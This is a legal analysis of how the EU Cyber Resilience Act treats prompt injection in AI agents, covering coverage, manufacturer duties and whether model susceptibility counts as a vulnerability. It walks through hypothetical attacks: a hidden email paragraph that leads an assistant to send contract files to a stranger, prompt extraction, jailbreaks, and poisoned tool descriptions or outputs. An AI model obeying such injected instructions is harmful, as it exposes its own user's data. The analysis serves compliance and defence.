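# Prompt injection and tool-integration weaknesses as vulnerabilities under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

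## How injected instructions reach an AI agent, and what the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act is a European Union law on the security of software and connected hardware. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. Prompt injection is a weakness of products that contain an AI language model. It occurs when the model follows text in its input as an instruction, against the intent of the product's maker or user. The Act does not mention prompt injection. Lawmakers aimed for "technology-neutral" requirements in its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). That leaves manufacturers, researchers and national authorities to work out how the rules on vulnerabilities apply to a weakness that often has no complete fix.

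The problem is most serious in AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to operate other software and carry out tasks such as reading mail, editing files or booking meetings.

### How text turns into action

A language model takes in a sequence of text and produces more text. An agent consists of such a model and an ordinary program around it. Before each step, the program assembles one sequence containing the maker's instructions, the user's request, a description of every tool the model may use, and any outside content the agent has fetched so far. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured line naming a function and the values to pass to it. The model only produces this line, and the program runs the function. The program then adds the result to the end of the sequence and sends it all back to the model, repeating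 this until the model produces a final answer.

Special markers usually separate the parts of a model's input sequence, and developers train their models to give the maker's and the user's words more weight than the contents of a web page, for example. But this training only produces a tendency, and no code stops a sentence in a web page from influencing the next output.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such second channel. To be useful, it must also let some outside text influence it. An assistant that a user has told to "do what Maria asks for in her email" can only comply if Maria's email steers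 it. The model therefore has to distinguish the email that should steer it from the one that should not, and no defence so far gets this right every time.

### An assistant that sends files to a stranger

Suppose company A sells an office assistant that runs on its customers' PCs. The assistant calls company B's language model over the internet and manages appointments through a calendar tool server that company C operates. A user asks the assistant to summarise the new mail and enter any meetings in the calendar.

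A's program fetches the unread messages, puts them into the sequence along with A's instructions, the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and sends it all to B's servers. One message, from a stranger, proposes a meeting. Further down, it has a paragraph, perhaps in white type on a white background, with instructions for any AI model processing the message to collect the user's contract files and email them to an outside address. B's model returns a tool call that searches the documents folder. A's program runs the search and adds the results to the sequence. The next tool call sends an email with the files attached, and A's program runs that too. The model then writes its summary, and the user sees only a list of meetings.

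The stranger's text went from the mail server to the PC and then to B, which sent a command back to the PC. The files then left through the user's mail account, with the user's permissions. The stranger stole no password and ran no malicious code, and a firewall would register an ordinary email from an authorised user. C's server did not malfunction, and the attack would have worked without it.

Two separate weaknesses contributed to this. B's model followed an instruction that it should have treated as content. This is model-level susceptibility, a general tendency that the model would bring to any other product built on it. A built an assistant in which a model that had just processed a stranger's mail could open the documents folder and send attachments to an unknown address without anyone's confirmation. This is a tool-integration weakness, a flaw in how an agent connects to tools, data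 or permissions. A can address it without changing the model, for instance by requiring the user's approval before anything goes to a new recipient, or by blocking access to the documents folder while unread mail is in the sequence. B's model would be just as susceptible, but this particular email would no longer get the files out.

### Other ways in

The email attack is an indirect injection, because the instruction arrived in content that the agent fetched. In a direct injection, the user writes the instruction. For example, a user may find wording that gets the model to print A's own instructions, even though A told it to keep them confidential. This discloses A's data to A's own customer. Direct injection does more damage where one assistant serves many people and has wider access than any of them, because one user can then obtain another's records.

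Jailbreaking instead targets the limits that the model's developer trained into it. Someone who gets B's model to write instructions for a weapon has jailbroken it, even if no product or tool was involved and no data left anyone's computer. Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and a single text can do both. The difference matters in a legal analysis because a jailbreak may not harm anyone whose system is involved, while an indirect injection nearly always works against the agent's own user.

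The remaining routes run through tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers functions to an AI agent, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 so that a tool built once would work with any agent that supports the protocol. An MCP server supplies a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the values it expects. The agent's program copies these descriptions into the sequence because the model needs them to choose a tool. The model therefore processes text written by whoever wrote the descriptions before the user has asked for anything.

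A poisoned tool description contains an instruction to the model. If C turned hostile, or an intruder took over its server, the entry for "create appointment" could include an instruction to first read a private file and put its contents in the notes field. The file would then go from the user's PC to C's server inside what looks like a normal calendar entry. Even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, the description is in the sequence and can affect how the model uses the other tools. A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved it.

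Poisoned tool output is a form of indirect injection that arrives later, in the result of a call, and it can come through a server that is not hostile. For example, a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation with an instruction in the title. When C's server returns the day's appointments, the instruction enters the sequence with them. An investigator who traces the malicious text to C therefore still has to find out who put it there.

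### The Act in outline

The Act covers "products with digital elements" ("products" for short), meaning software and hardware whose normal use includes a data connection to a device or network, along with some of the remote processing behind them. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, defined as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. Company A is a manufacturer. Whether B is also one for its model, and C for its tool server, depends on how they supply them.

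An importer is a person or company established in the EU that places a non-EU manufacturer's product on the EU market, and a distributor is anyone further down the supply chain who passes a product on unchanged. Both must check the manufacturer's compliance, hold back products that fall short and tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Countdown To Compliance* (2026). Open-source software stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use, face a lighter regime. Their reporting duties begin only in December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. That may matter for tool servers, many of which are open source.

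The customer who lost the files has no duties under the Act, which binds only those who make or supply products, but may have duties under other laws. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions overlapping reporting duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the NIS 2 Directive on the security of important organisations.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, and the reporting duty since 11 September 2026. Nearly everything else applies from 11 December 2027. The Irish National Cyber Security Centre's guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), describes products that were on sale before that date as exempt from the design rules but fully subject to reporting if they are currently available on the EU market. If A launched its assistant in 2025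 and still sells it, A already has to report.

Annex I sets out the design rules. A product must reach the market with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning ones that an adversary could use in practice. Several other requirements seem to fit the office assistant closely. Products must protect the integrity of data and commands against manipulation that the user has not authorised, limit their attack surfaces, and reduce the impact of an incident. After a sale, the second part of the annex requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay, test regularly, and have a policy on coordinated disclosure, under which a finder tells the supplier first and the two agree when the flaw becomes public. How much of this A can achieve depends on its risk assessment. Orrick reports the European Commission's view that, in this assessment, a manufacturer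 may not substitute its own risk tolerance or cost considerations for the level of security that the risks call for.

Until December 2027, manufacturers' main obligation under the Act is to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those with reliable evidence of malicious use, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

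The manufacturer files each of these reports once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT), the national body that receives and coordinates such reports, in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. ENISA normally receives it at the same time. That CSIRT then forwards it to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is available.

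A CVE ID is a public label, such as "CVE-2026-" followed by a number, that gives a disclosed vulnerability a common name. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these labels, and they are often the suppliers of the affected products. The Act's definition of a vulnerability does not require a CVE ID, so the lack of one is no reason for A to stay silent.

### Fines and enforcement

Member states enforce the Act, and each sets its own penalty rules within the limits in Article 64, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024). The highest fines are for breaches of Annex I, the manufacturer's general duties in Article 13 and the reporting duty in Article 14. According to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), these fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €600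 million.

Market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks whether toys or electrical goods are safe to sell, impose the fines. When several countries pursue one company for the same infringement, each should take the others' fines into account. Microenterprises and small enterprises (fewer than 50 staff, with a ceiling on turnover or assets) face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards face no fines at all.

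It is less clear when the fines begin. Recital 126 sets 11 December 2027 as the Act's general starting date, with exceptions for the reporting duty and the rules on assessment bodies but not for penalties. On that wording, a manufacturer that failed to report in the autumn of 2026 would have broken a binding duty without risking a fine under Article 64, although national law might provide another sanction. Jones Day mentions the fines and the September deadline together but does not address this gap, and it would be rash for a company to rely on it.

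### The standing of the Commission's guidance

On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance C(2026) 5252 on applying the Act. Its more than 80 pages include 67 worked examples and cover scope, software updates, support periods and reporting. The Commission calls the guidance non-binding in the accompanying announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and no court has yet ruled on these questions.

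Accounts differ on whether the Commission has formally adopted the guidance. Orrick says it was adopted on 27 July. According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a page of the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission only approved a draft that day, and the guidance would be adopted and start to apply once every language version was ready. The second account is more specific and probably right. By late November 2026 the Commission was offering the text in all 24 official languages, so that condition seems to have been met, but the Commission does not seem to have announced formal adoption by early December.

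For a manufacturer handling an incident, it matters little that the guidance has not yet been adopted, because its wording is unlikely to change and it would not be binding even after adoption. Market surveillance authorities will probably use it as their reference point in the meantime, so a company that reads the Act differently should be ready to defend its reading to them. The Commission may also add to the guidance. Orrick expects that future guidance could address how the Act fits together with the EU's AI Act, the area where a product like A's assistant would raise the most questions.

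## Establishing which product is covered and who answers for the weakness

The duty to report applies to products, so when an attacker manipulates an AI agent, the agent's maker must first determine whether it counts as a product under the Act. That depends mainly on where the software runs, and an agent often runs in several places at once.

### Software that runs on the user's side

The Act counts a product's "remote data processing solutions" as part of the product, but does not say whether a program that people only open in a browser is itself a product. In its final guidance, the Commission takes the view that it is not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the rule as covering software that users obtain and operate on their own side, but not software that runs elsewhere and that they only access. A downloaded phone app is therefore a product, while a web application that people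 reach only through a browser is covered only if it supports a function of some product.

The March 2026 draft of that text, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear because it treated each "download or remote access" as creating a new copy for the user. Under that wording, an online service might have counted as a product.

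The line in the final text is the Commission's interpretation, though it has support in the Act. Recital 12 leaves out cloud services designed and developed by someone other than a product's manufacturer, and notes that the NIS 2 Directive applies to cloud computing. The Act also counts remote processing as part of a product only where the product needs it to function, a condition that would be largely unnecessary if every online service were already a product. The argument for a wider reading is that the Act defines software simply as computer code in an information system, and that supplying software "for use" could describe a web subscription. A court could accept this reading, but the recitals make it harder to defend.

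Any agent has the data connection that the Act requires of a product, but the Act covers an agent only if its maker supplies it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff does not supply it to anyone else, so it is probably not the agent's manufacturer under the Act.

### When a server belongs to the product

A server can still fall under the Act as part of a product that runs on the user's side. Article 3(2) requires that the processing takes place at a distance, that the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and that the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had this done under its responsibility. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance keeps this test and illustrates it with the same five products as the draft, including a banking app and an e-reader.

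Whether processing happens at a distance is rarely disputed. The European Commission's draft describes this as processing outside the user's own environment, which includes a server on the manufacturer's premises as well as a public cloud. The condition about functions is broad, covering signing in, synchronising files and receiving updates as well as the product's main purpose. A function counts even if the user could also perform it by hand. Collecting usage statistics does not count, because the product works without it.

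Most cases depend on who developed the software. Software written by an outside firm counts only if the firm builds it solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer owns the result. A standard service that the manufacturer licenses does not count, even if slightly modified. It does not matter who operates the server. In *The new CRA guidance in practice*, SCHUTZWERK also concludes from the final text that a manufacturer's own application on rented infrastructure can be part of its product.

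The Commission does not extend this to the manufacturer's whole computer system. In its banking example, the product includes the interface that receives the app's requests but not the ledger behind it. For an agent, the product would likewise include the server that assembles the model's input but not the billing system.

Anything that passes the test also counts as part of the product for reporting purposes. A flaw in company A's server code is then a flaw in A's office assistant, even if nothing on the user's PC is defective.

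### Five ways to deliver an agent

| Form of agent | Does the Act cover it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Installed assistant | Yes | The user runs the program on their own device |
| Browser extension | Yes | The final guidance treats extensions as locally installed software |
| Coding tool with a cloud back end | Yes, including a back end that the maker developed | The local program cannot do its work without the server |
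| Web-only chatbot | Not by itself | The user only accesses it |
| Locally run tool server | Yes, if someone supplies it commercially | It runs on the user's machine, but much of this software is free and open source |

The Act reaches furthest from the user's device when it applies to coding tools. Such a tool often consists of a small program in the developer's editor and a server that selects files, assembles the model's input and sometimes runs code in a separate copy of the project. For example, a stranger might hide an instruction in a bug report that causes the agent, working on the server, to copy an access key into a public comment. The weakness lies in a covered product because the server supports the installed program, even though nothing happened on the developer's laptop.

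Coverage is harder to determine if the manufacturer also lets customers start the same job from a web page, and the attack hits a customer who never installed anything. The flawed server is part of a covered product, but this customer was using an uncovered service. The Commission's draft requires a manufacturer whose server supports several products to document the server for each one, but it does not address a server shared between a product and an uncovered service. A cautious manufacturer would treat the flaw as present in the installed product, since the same code serves both, and then check whether anyone has exploited it there.

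Whether the Act covers a chatbot can depend on how its maker packages it. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance covers apps built with web technology if the maker packages them to run on the user's device, but excludes progressive web apps, which are websites that a browser can pin to the home screen like an app. A chatbot's web page therefore falls under the Act if its maker wraps it in an installable desktop program, but not if the user just pins the page from the browser.

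Suppose A sells the assistant both as an installed program and as a website, with the same server code and the same model from company B, and the stranger's email causes both versions to send out contract files. If there is reliable evidence of exploitation, A must notify the authorities about the installed version. If A offered the assistant only as a website, the Act would require nothing, although the victims would have lost the same files.

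A might have other duties for the website under the GDPR or under NIS 2, which covers cloud providers of medium size and above. The installed version's server may fall under both NIS 2 and the Act. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, lists this overlap among the concerns the Commission left unresolved.

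A tool server that runs on the user's own machine is the kind of software the Act covers, even if it comes as readable source code, as long as it is supplied commercially. Under recital 18, providing free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise is not a commercial activity. A maker can monetise software without charging a price for it. According to Orrick, free software can count as placed on the market if it earns money for another product or service, or if users must hand over personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. A free tool server meant to connect agents to its maker's paid calendar service might well meet the first condition. If the maker hosts the server and agents reach it over the internet, it is a remote service and not a product on its own.

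### The status of a model that another company runs

A remains the manufacturer of its assistant whatever it buys from others. The law firm CMS applies this to AI models, whether they come through a commercial interface or are open source. How much of B's weakness becomes A's legal problem depends partly on whether B's model counts as part of A's remote data processing, a third-party component, or an external dependency like a phone network.

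The argument for treating the model as remote data processing is that the assistant can do nothing without it. The aim in Recital 11, that manufacturers should secure their products in their entirety wherever the processing happens, also supports this. But B developed the model for all its customers, and A merely pays for access. *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), from the European technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that the definition excludes general-purpose cloud services that the provider did not develop for a particular product. The Commission reaches the same result in its e-reader example, where the maker stores customers' books with an outside storage service that is necessary but is not the maker's remote data processing.

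The answer changes if A runs a model itself. In the draft, the Commission treats an application that a manufacturer acquires and deploys on a rented platform as the manufacturer's own. On that basis, an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, would probably be a component of A's remote data processing once A runs it on its servers. A model that B trained solely for A, to A's specifications and for A to own, would also be part of A's remote data processing. If B only fine-tunes its standard model, giving it some further training on A's examples, the result looks more like the slightly modified standard service that the Commission excludes.

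An external dependency is something a product relies on but does not contain. The manufacturer must protect the product against the failure or misuse of the dependency, but does not have to vet the dependency's supplier. The argument for treating B's model as an external dependency rests on the wording of Article 13(5), which requires due diligence when a manufacturer integrates components, and no part of B's model enters A's program. The Commission's draft is tentative on this point, describing third-party cloud services as "similar to" third-party components and the manufacturer's duty as similar to due diligence.

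However, the Commission's example of an external dependency is a smartphone's 5G network, which it regards as only a communication channel. B's model computes the commands that A's program then executes, so it is much closer to another of the draft's examples, a banking app with a customer support chat that an outside provider wrote and runs. The bank needs the chat for one of the app's functions but did not develop it, so it must treat the chat like a component. The Commission warns that an attacker could use the chat to deliver malicious content to users. It suggests isolating the chat from the core banking features, controlling data flows and validating content. An agent's maker could apply all three measures to a model's output.

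The best reading is therefore to treat B's model like a component. Summaries of the final text support this. The technology consultancy Star reports that necessary third-party processing counts as a third-party component, which calls for due diligence but stays outside the product's conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a product meets the Act's requirements). This reading rests on analogy, though, because none of the Commission's five worked examples involves an AI model.

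Due diligence on a model is difficult in practice. The Commission accepts evidence about a cloud supplier such as proof of NIS 2 compliance or certification under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. This may show that B protects its servers well, but it reveals little about how often B's model follows an instruction in a stranger's email. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), prepared by its staff and not representing its official position, list more useful steps for components in general, such as simulating attacks and isolating the riskiest components.

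A has to keep doing this because, as CMS warns, a provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight. The Commission's draft does not treat a major change to a supplier's service as a substantial modification of the product, so the product does not legally become a new one. A may still have to revise its risk assessment, adjust its safeguards or change supplier. The Commission suggests putting security guarantees in the contract and encourages manufacturers to make sure that suppliers tell them about changes.

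Downloading an open model avoids surprise updates, but the model may contain malicious code. CMS cites security researchers who found around 100 models on a large public repository that run such code when loaded.

### Reporting a vulnerability that came from a supplier

Many products share components, so one flaw can exist in hundreds of products. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance requires a manufacturer to report an actively exploited vulnerability that originates in a third-party component only if the vulnerability is exploitable in its own product and someone has exploited it there. Otherwise, reporting is voluntary.

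The final guidance sets a narrower duty to notify than the Commission staff's earlier FAQs. Under the FAQs, a manufacturer must notify if its product contains an actively exploited vulnerability originating from a component, unless the vulnerability cannot be exploited in that product. Suppose manufacturer A's assistant contains an exploitable flaw from a widely used tool library, but an attacker has exploited that flaw only in a competitor's product. A reader of the FAQs could conclude that A had to notify, whereas the final guidance lets A choose.

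The Act's wording gives some support to the wider reading. Article 14(1) covers any actively exploited vulnerability that the product contains, and the definition in Article 3(42) refers to exploitation by a malicious actor "in a system", without specifying whose. Recital 68 gives some support to the narrower reading, because it describes a breach that results from a flaw in one of the manufacturer's own products. Since the guidance does not bind a court, A has a reason to notify voluntarily in the middle case, particularly if an attack on its own customers looks likely.

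The narrower rule matters a great deal for prompt injection. If the susceptibility of B's model is legally a vulnerability, then under the wider reading one successful attack on any product built on that model could oblige the makers of all the others to notify. Under the final guidance, each maker has to consider only whether an attacker has succeeded against its own product. CVE IDs follow separate rules, under which a flaw shared by many products can have a single ID.

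### Reporting upstream and sharing fixes

Article 13(6), reproduced by Springlex, concerns reports to suppliers rather than authorities. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in an integrated component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, which the software industry calls reporting "upstream". The manufacturer must also address the vulnerability in its own product and, if it develops a modification that fixes the component, share the relevant code or documentation. Like the rest of Article 13, the duty applies only from 11 December 2027, so until then A would be doing this voluntarily or under a contract.

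Under the European Commission's draft guidance, manufacturers must report only vulnerabilities in a component itself, in the version they use. They do not have to report vulnerabilities that arise from the way the component interacts with their own code or with other components. If integration reveals behaviour of the component that was hard to see in isolation, the Commission encourages manufacturers to tell the supplier but does not require it.

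This exclusion covers many agent failures. If A's assistant sends attachments to unknown addresses without asking, the fault is in how A connected the model to the mail account, and A has nothing to report to B. If an open-source calendar tool server runs any text in an appointment's title as a system command, the fault is in the component, and A has to tell its maintainer. B's model falls between these cases because the model itself is susceptible to prompt injection, but the harm depended on the tools A attached to it.

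A manufacturer also need not report upstream if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer has split off its own version of an open-source component and no longer relies on the original project for updates. A local copy that is regularly synchronised with the original does not qualify. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance adds an exception for manufacturers that can confirm the supplier already knows of the vulnerability. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also use the supplier's established disclosure channels, especially if early publicity about an unpatched flaw could increase the risk.

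The duty to share fixes also has limits. Under the draft, a manufacturer should, where appropriate, send the fix in a form the maintainer's tools can process, such as a proposed change to the source code, and under a compatible licence if the component is open source. The maintainer may refuse the fix. The Cybersecurity Coalition objected that this format did not suit existing practice, and reports that the final text allows more flexible methods.

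If a supplier has already issued a fix, a manufacturer that reduces the risk elsewhere in its product, for instance by changing a setting, has no fix to share. The draft mentions only that situation, but the wording of Article 13(6) leads to the same result in other cases, because it concerns modifications that address the vulnerability in the component. If A adds a confirmation step before its assistant sends mail, it has changed its own program, not B's model, so it has no fix to share.

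### What A, B and C each owe

In the email attack, A is the only one of the three companies with a possible duty to notify under the Act. The assistant is A's product and the files left through A's code, so A does not need to settle the status of B's model before acting. CMS says that with commercial models the vulnerability is typically in the integration rather than the model, and gives indirect prompt injection as its example. This oversimplifies the cause, because the model's susceptibility also contributed. But A controls the integration, so it is a sensible place to look first.

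B offers its model only through an interface over the internet, and the Act does not make B a manufacturer for such a remote service. Under the Commission's FAQs, the maker of a component likewise has to notify only if it has placed the component on the market. If B also sells its own desktop assistant, the model service is part of that product as remote data processing, because B designed and developed the software that runs the model. If the same email worked there too, B would have to consider its own notification, because the susceptibility would be a flaw in part of its own product rather than come from a supplier, as it does in A's assistant.

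A might still want to warn B about the attack. If the email used a new technique that works reliably against B's model, the FAQs and the draft guidance at least encourage this kind of exchange, and from December 2027 Article 13(6) might require it. A could argue that B already knows its models sometimes follow injected instructions. But it is unclear whether knowing about a general tendency amounts to knowing about the particular vulnerability, and A can send B the details with very little effort.

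C's calendar server worked as intended, so C has no duty under the Act. Suppose instead that an intruder poisons C's tool descriptions, and A's assistant then sends private files to the intruder. If C hosts the server, C is still only providing a remote service and has no duty under the Act, though NIS 2 may apply to it. A would have to examine whether the intruder exploited a vulnerability in the assistant, such as the lack of any check on changed tool descriptions.

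If C sells the server as a program that customers install, C is a manufacturer too, and both companies may have to notify, each for its own product. If a volunteer publishes the server free of charge, A has to deal with the weakness alone. According to the FAQs, from December 2027 a manufacturer in that position should disable the affected function, replace the component or write its own patch.

If C is hostile, A's report under Article 13(6) would go to the person who planted the vulnerability. The Commission's exception for suppliers who already know about a vulnerability would presumably excuse A from reporting it. A should also stop using C's server.

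All of this assumes that A chose C's server and built it into the assistant. Many agents instead let users add any tool server. A server that the user connects is better seen as part of the environment A's product operates in, so A would have no duty to vet C or report flaws to C. But if A provides a menu for adding servers, it can foresee that someone will add a bad one, so A has to cover that case in its risk assessment and build the protection into the assistant itself.

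## Deciding whether susceptibility to injected instructions is a vulnerability

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, so company A must next decide whether its office assistant has a vulnerability. It must report severe incidents either way.

Under Article 3(40) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product with digital elements" that a cyber threat could exploit. Article 3(41) defines an exploitable vulnerability as one with "the potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions".

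Article 3(40) sets a low threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, and the duties to report and handle vulnerabilities start from that definition. Article 3(41) sets a higher threshold for an exploitable vulnerability. From December 2027, manufacturers must not place a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A could therefore have a vulnerability that it must document and manage but that does not stop it from releasing the assistant. The CVE Program, which maintains the international list of vulnerability identifiers, has its own definition, so a weakness that meets the Act's definition may not receive a CVE ID.

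### The wording, element by element

Any one of "weakness", "susceptibility" or "flaw" is enough for this part of the definition. "Flaw" suggests that somebody made a mistake, but the other two words do not. A wooden house is susceptible to fire even if it was built correctly, and an assistant is susceptible in the same sense if a stranger's email can steer it. A court would also compare the other language versions of the Act, which are equally authentic, but it would need a good reason to give one of the three listed words no effect.

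The words "of a product" narrow the definition much more. B's model is a remote service, not a product, so it has no vulnerability of its own under the Act, even if a researcher shows that it follows planted sentences every time. The NIS 2 Directive defines a vulnerability in almost the same words but includes services, so the finding could still count there. A's assistant, however, is a product, and it acted on the email. The definition treats all parts of a product alike, whether A wrote or bought them.

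Downloadable models raise another problem. The Act's definition of software, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), covers only computer code. Someone could argue that a model's trained parameters are numbers rather than code, so a company that sold only the parameters would not be selling software and the Act would not cover the model's susceptibility. This argument seems weak, because suppliers usually provide code to run the parameters, and the parameters determine what the computer does just as much as the code does. A's assistant is software either way, so A does not have to resolve the point.

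The Act takes the term "cyber threat" from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines it as any potential event or action that could damage or disrupt information systems, or otherwise harm their users or other people. An email with hidden instructions meets this definition.

Jailbreaks are a less clear case. A user who gets the assistant to write instructions for a weapon could indirectly harm other people, so on a very literal reading the user is a cyber threat. But Article 3(44), on incidents, ties a product's security to its ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text affects nobody's data, so it probably falls outside the definition. A manufacturer that sells its content filter as a security function would find this harder to argue.

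The European Commission's FAQs list factors relevant to "practical operational conditions", such as how far the product actually runs the vulnerable code, what access the attacker needs, and whether other safeguards already limit the attack. They give the example of a smartphone whose password check fails only if an attacker has the phone in hand and disturbs its circuits with a laser, a weakness that the manufacturer may treat as not exploitable. The office assistant is much easier to attack, because it passes every new email to the model and the attacker needs only the user's address. Most cases will therefore depend on the safeguards A has built around the model.

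Injected instructions often fail, and a manufacturer might argue that an adversary cannot "effectively" use an attack that rarely works. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the attacker can try again. If a planted email succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 87% for 100 emails. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that ignores a message once will often ignore it again, but an attacker can vary the wording or write to more users. A low success rate is a better defence if each attempt takes a lot of effort or money, or sets off an alarm at A.

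### The case for counting a model's susceptibility

The definition of a vulnerability in Article 3(40) includes the word "susceptibility" and does not require a coding error or an available fix. Other parts of the Act assume that a vulnerability can exist without a patch. Recital 112 describes an emergency in which attackers exploit known vulnerabilities in a widely used product and the manufacturer provides no patches. Annex I requires manufacturers to address vulnerabilities in relation to the risks, and treats security updates as one way of doing so. The European Commission's FAQs mention other ways, such as advice on workarounds, changes to the user manual and instructions for disabling the affected feature.

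The US cybersecurity agency CISA sets stricter conditions for its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024), CISA includes a vulnerability only if it has a CVE ID and clear guidance on how to remedy it. A weakness with no known remedy could not enter that catalogue, but it can meet the definition of a vulnerability in Article 3(40).

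Lawmakers had also used the word "vulnerabilities" for weaknesses of AI models in the AI Act, which they signed four months before the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. It also requires measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities", such as manipulated training data and inputs crafted to make a model err. Crafted inputs exploit a general tendency of machine-learning models, as prompt injection does, so lawmakers did not think that a vulnerability had to be a defect in one company's code.

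Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, though, and A's office assistant would not normally be a high-risk system. The AI Act is still relevant because, under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's Annex I can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This would make little sense if Annex I left out the weaknesses of models. Recital 77 of the AI Act also supports reading Annex I to include them, because under it the Cyber Resilience Act's risk assessment for such a system should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities.

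But the shortcut applies only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity also demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires. A sceptic could argue that lawmakers added this condition because Annex I alone does not cover the weaknesses of models. The AI Act therefore supports counting susceptibility as a vulnerability, but it does not settle what the definition in the Cyber Resilience Act means.

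### The case against

Opponents can argue that a weakness "of a product" must make that product worse than it ought to be. All current language models sometimes follow injected instructions, so the tendency belongs to the technology and not to A's assistant in particular. Similarly, people don't usually say that an email program has a vulnerability because its users sometimes fall for fraudulent messages.

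The comparison with fraud does not quite work, because a person who falls for a fraudulent message has read it and made a decision, whereas A's own product carried out the stranger's instruction. Security specialists have also long accepted that a whole industry can share a vulnerability. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that infers another program's data by exploiting the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. Nearly all modern processors did this by design, and later changes reduced the risk without removing it. Manufacturers still treated Spectre as a vulnerability, and the CVE list includes it.

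A better objection is that the harm depends heavily on the product around the model. Given the same planted sentence, the same model might write an odd summary in one product and give away files in another, because the products differ in their tools, permissions and confirmations. A controls these in its own assistant. If A thinks of the model's tendency as the vulnerability, it may wait for B to improve the model when it should be restricting the assistant. The Act's definition of risk combines the size of a possible loss with its likelihood, and both depend heavily on the product. The European Commission's draft guidance is consistent with this objection because it distinguishes component flaws from integration flaws, though it does so only for reports to suppliers.

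This shows that a bad integration is a vulnerability, but it doesn't rule out that the susceptibility is one too. An attack can require two weaknesses, each of which meets the definition. Lawmakers also addressed real-world use in a separate definition, Article 3(41). If Article 3(40) already required a weakness to be dangerous in a particular product, the two definitions would mean nearly the same thing.

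Opponents can add that authorities would still have some power if susceptibility did not count as a vulnerability. Under recital 111, market surveillance authorities can act against a product that complies with the Act but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk, and can even require its withdrawal. But that power applies product by product, and it would not give the national CSIRTs early warning when attackers start using a new technique.

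The better reading of the Act's wording is that a finished product's susceptibility to injected instructions is a vulnerability, and that Article 3(41) then separates the dangerous cases from the others. This reading is only more likely than not to be right, because a court would also consider its consequences.

### Whether agents could still be sold

One argument against counting susceptibility to injected instructions as a vulnerability is that lawmakers cannot have intended the result. Language models in general are susceptible, so every agent would have a known exploitable vulnerability, and Annex I would keep all agents off the market from 11 December 2027. This argument works only if the susceptibility is exploitable in every agent and known to every manufacturer, and if Annex I forbids the sale regardless of the risk.

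Susceptibility to injected instructions is not exploitable in every agent. If an assistant processes only notes the user has typed, a stranger has no way to inject instructions. An assistant that asks before sending anything to a new recipient may still follow an injected instruction to send files, but the files are not sent unless the user approves. Under the FAQs, such safeguards count when a manufacturer assesses exploitability. Approval is an imperfect safeguard, because people approve requests without reading them.

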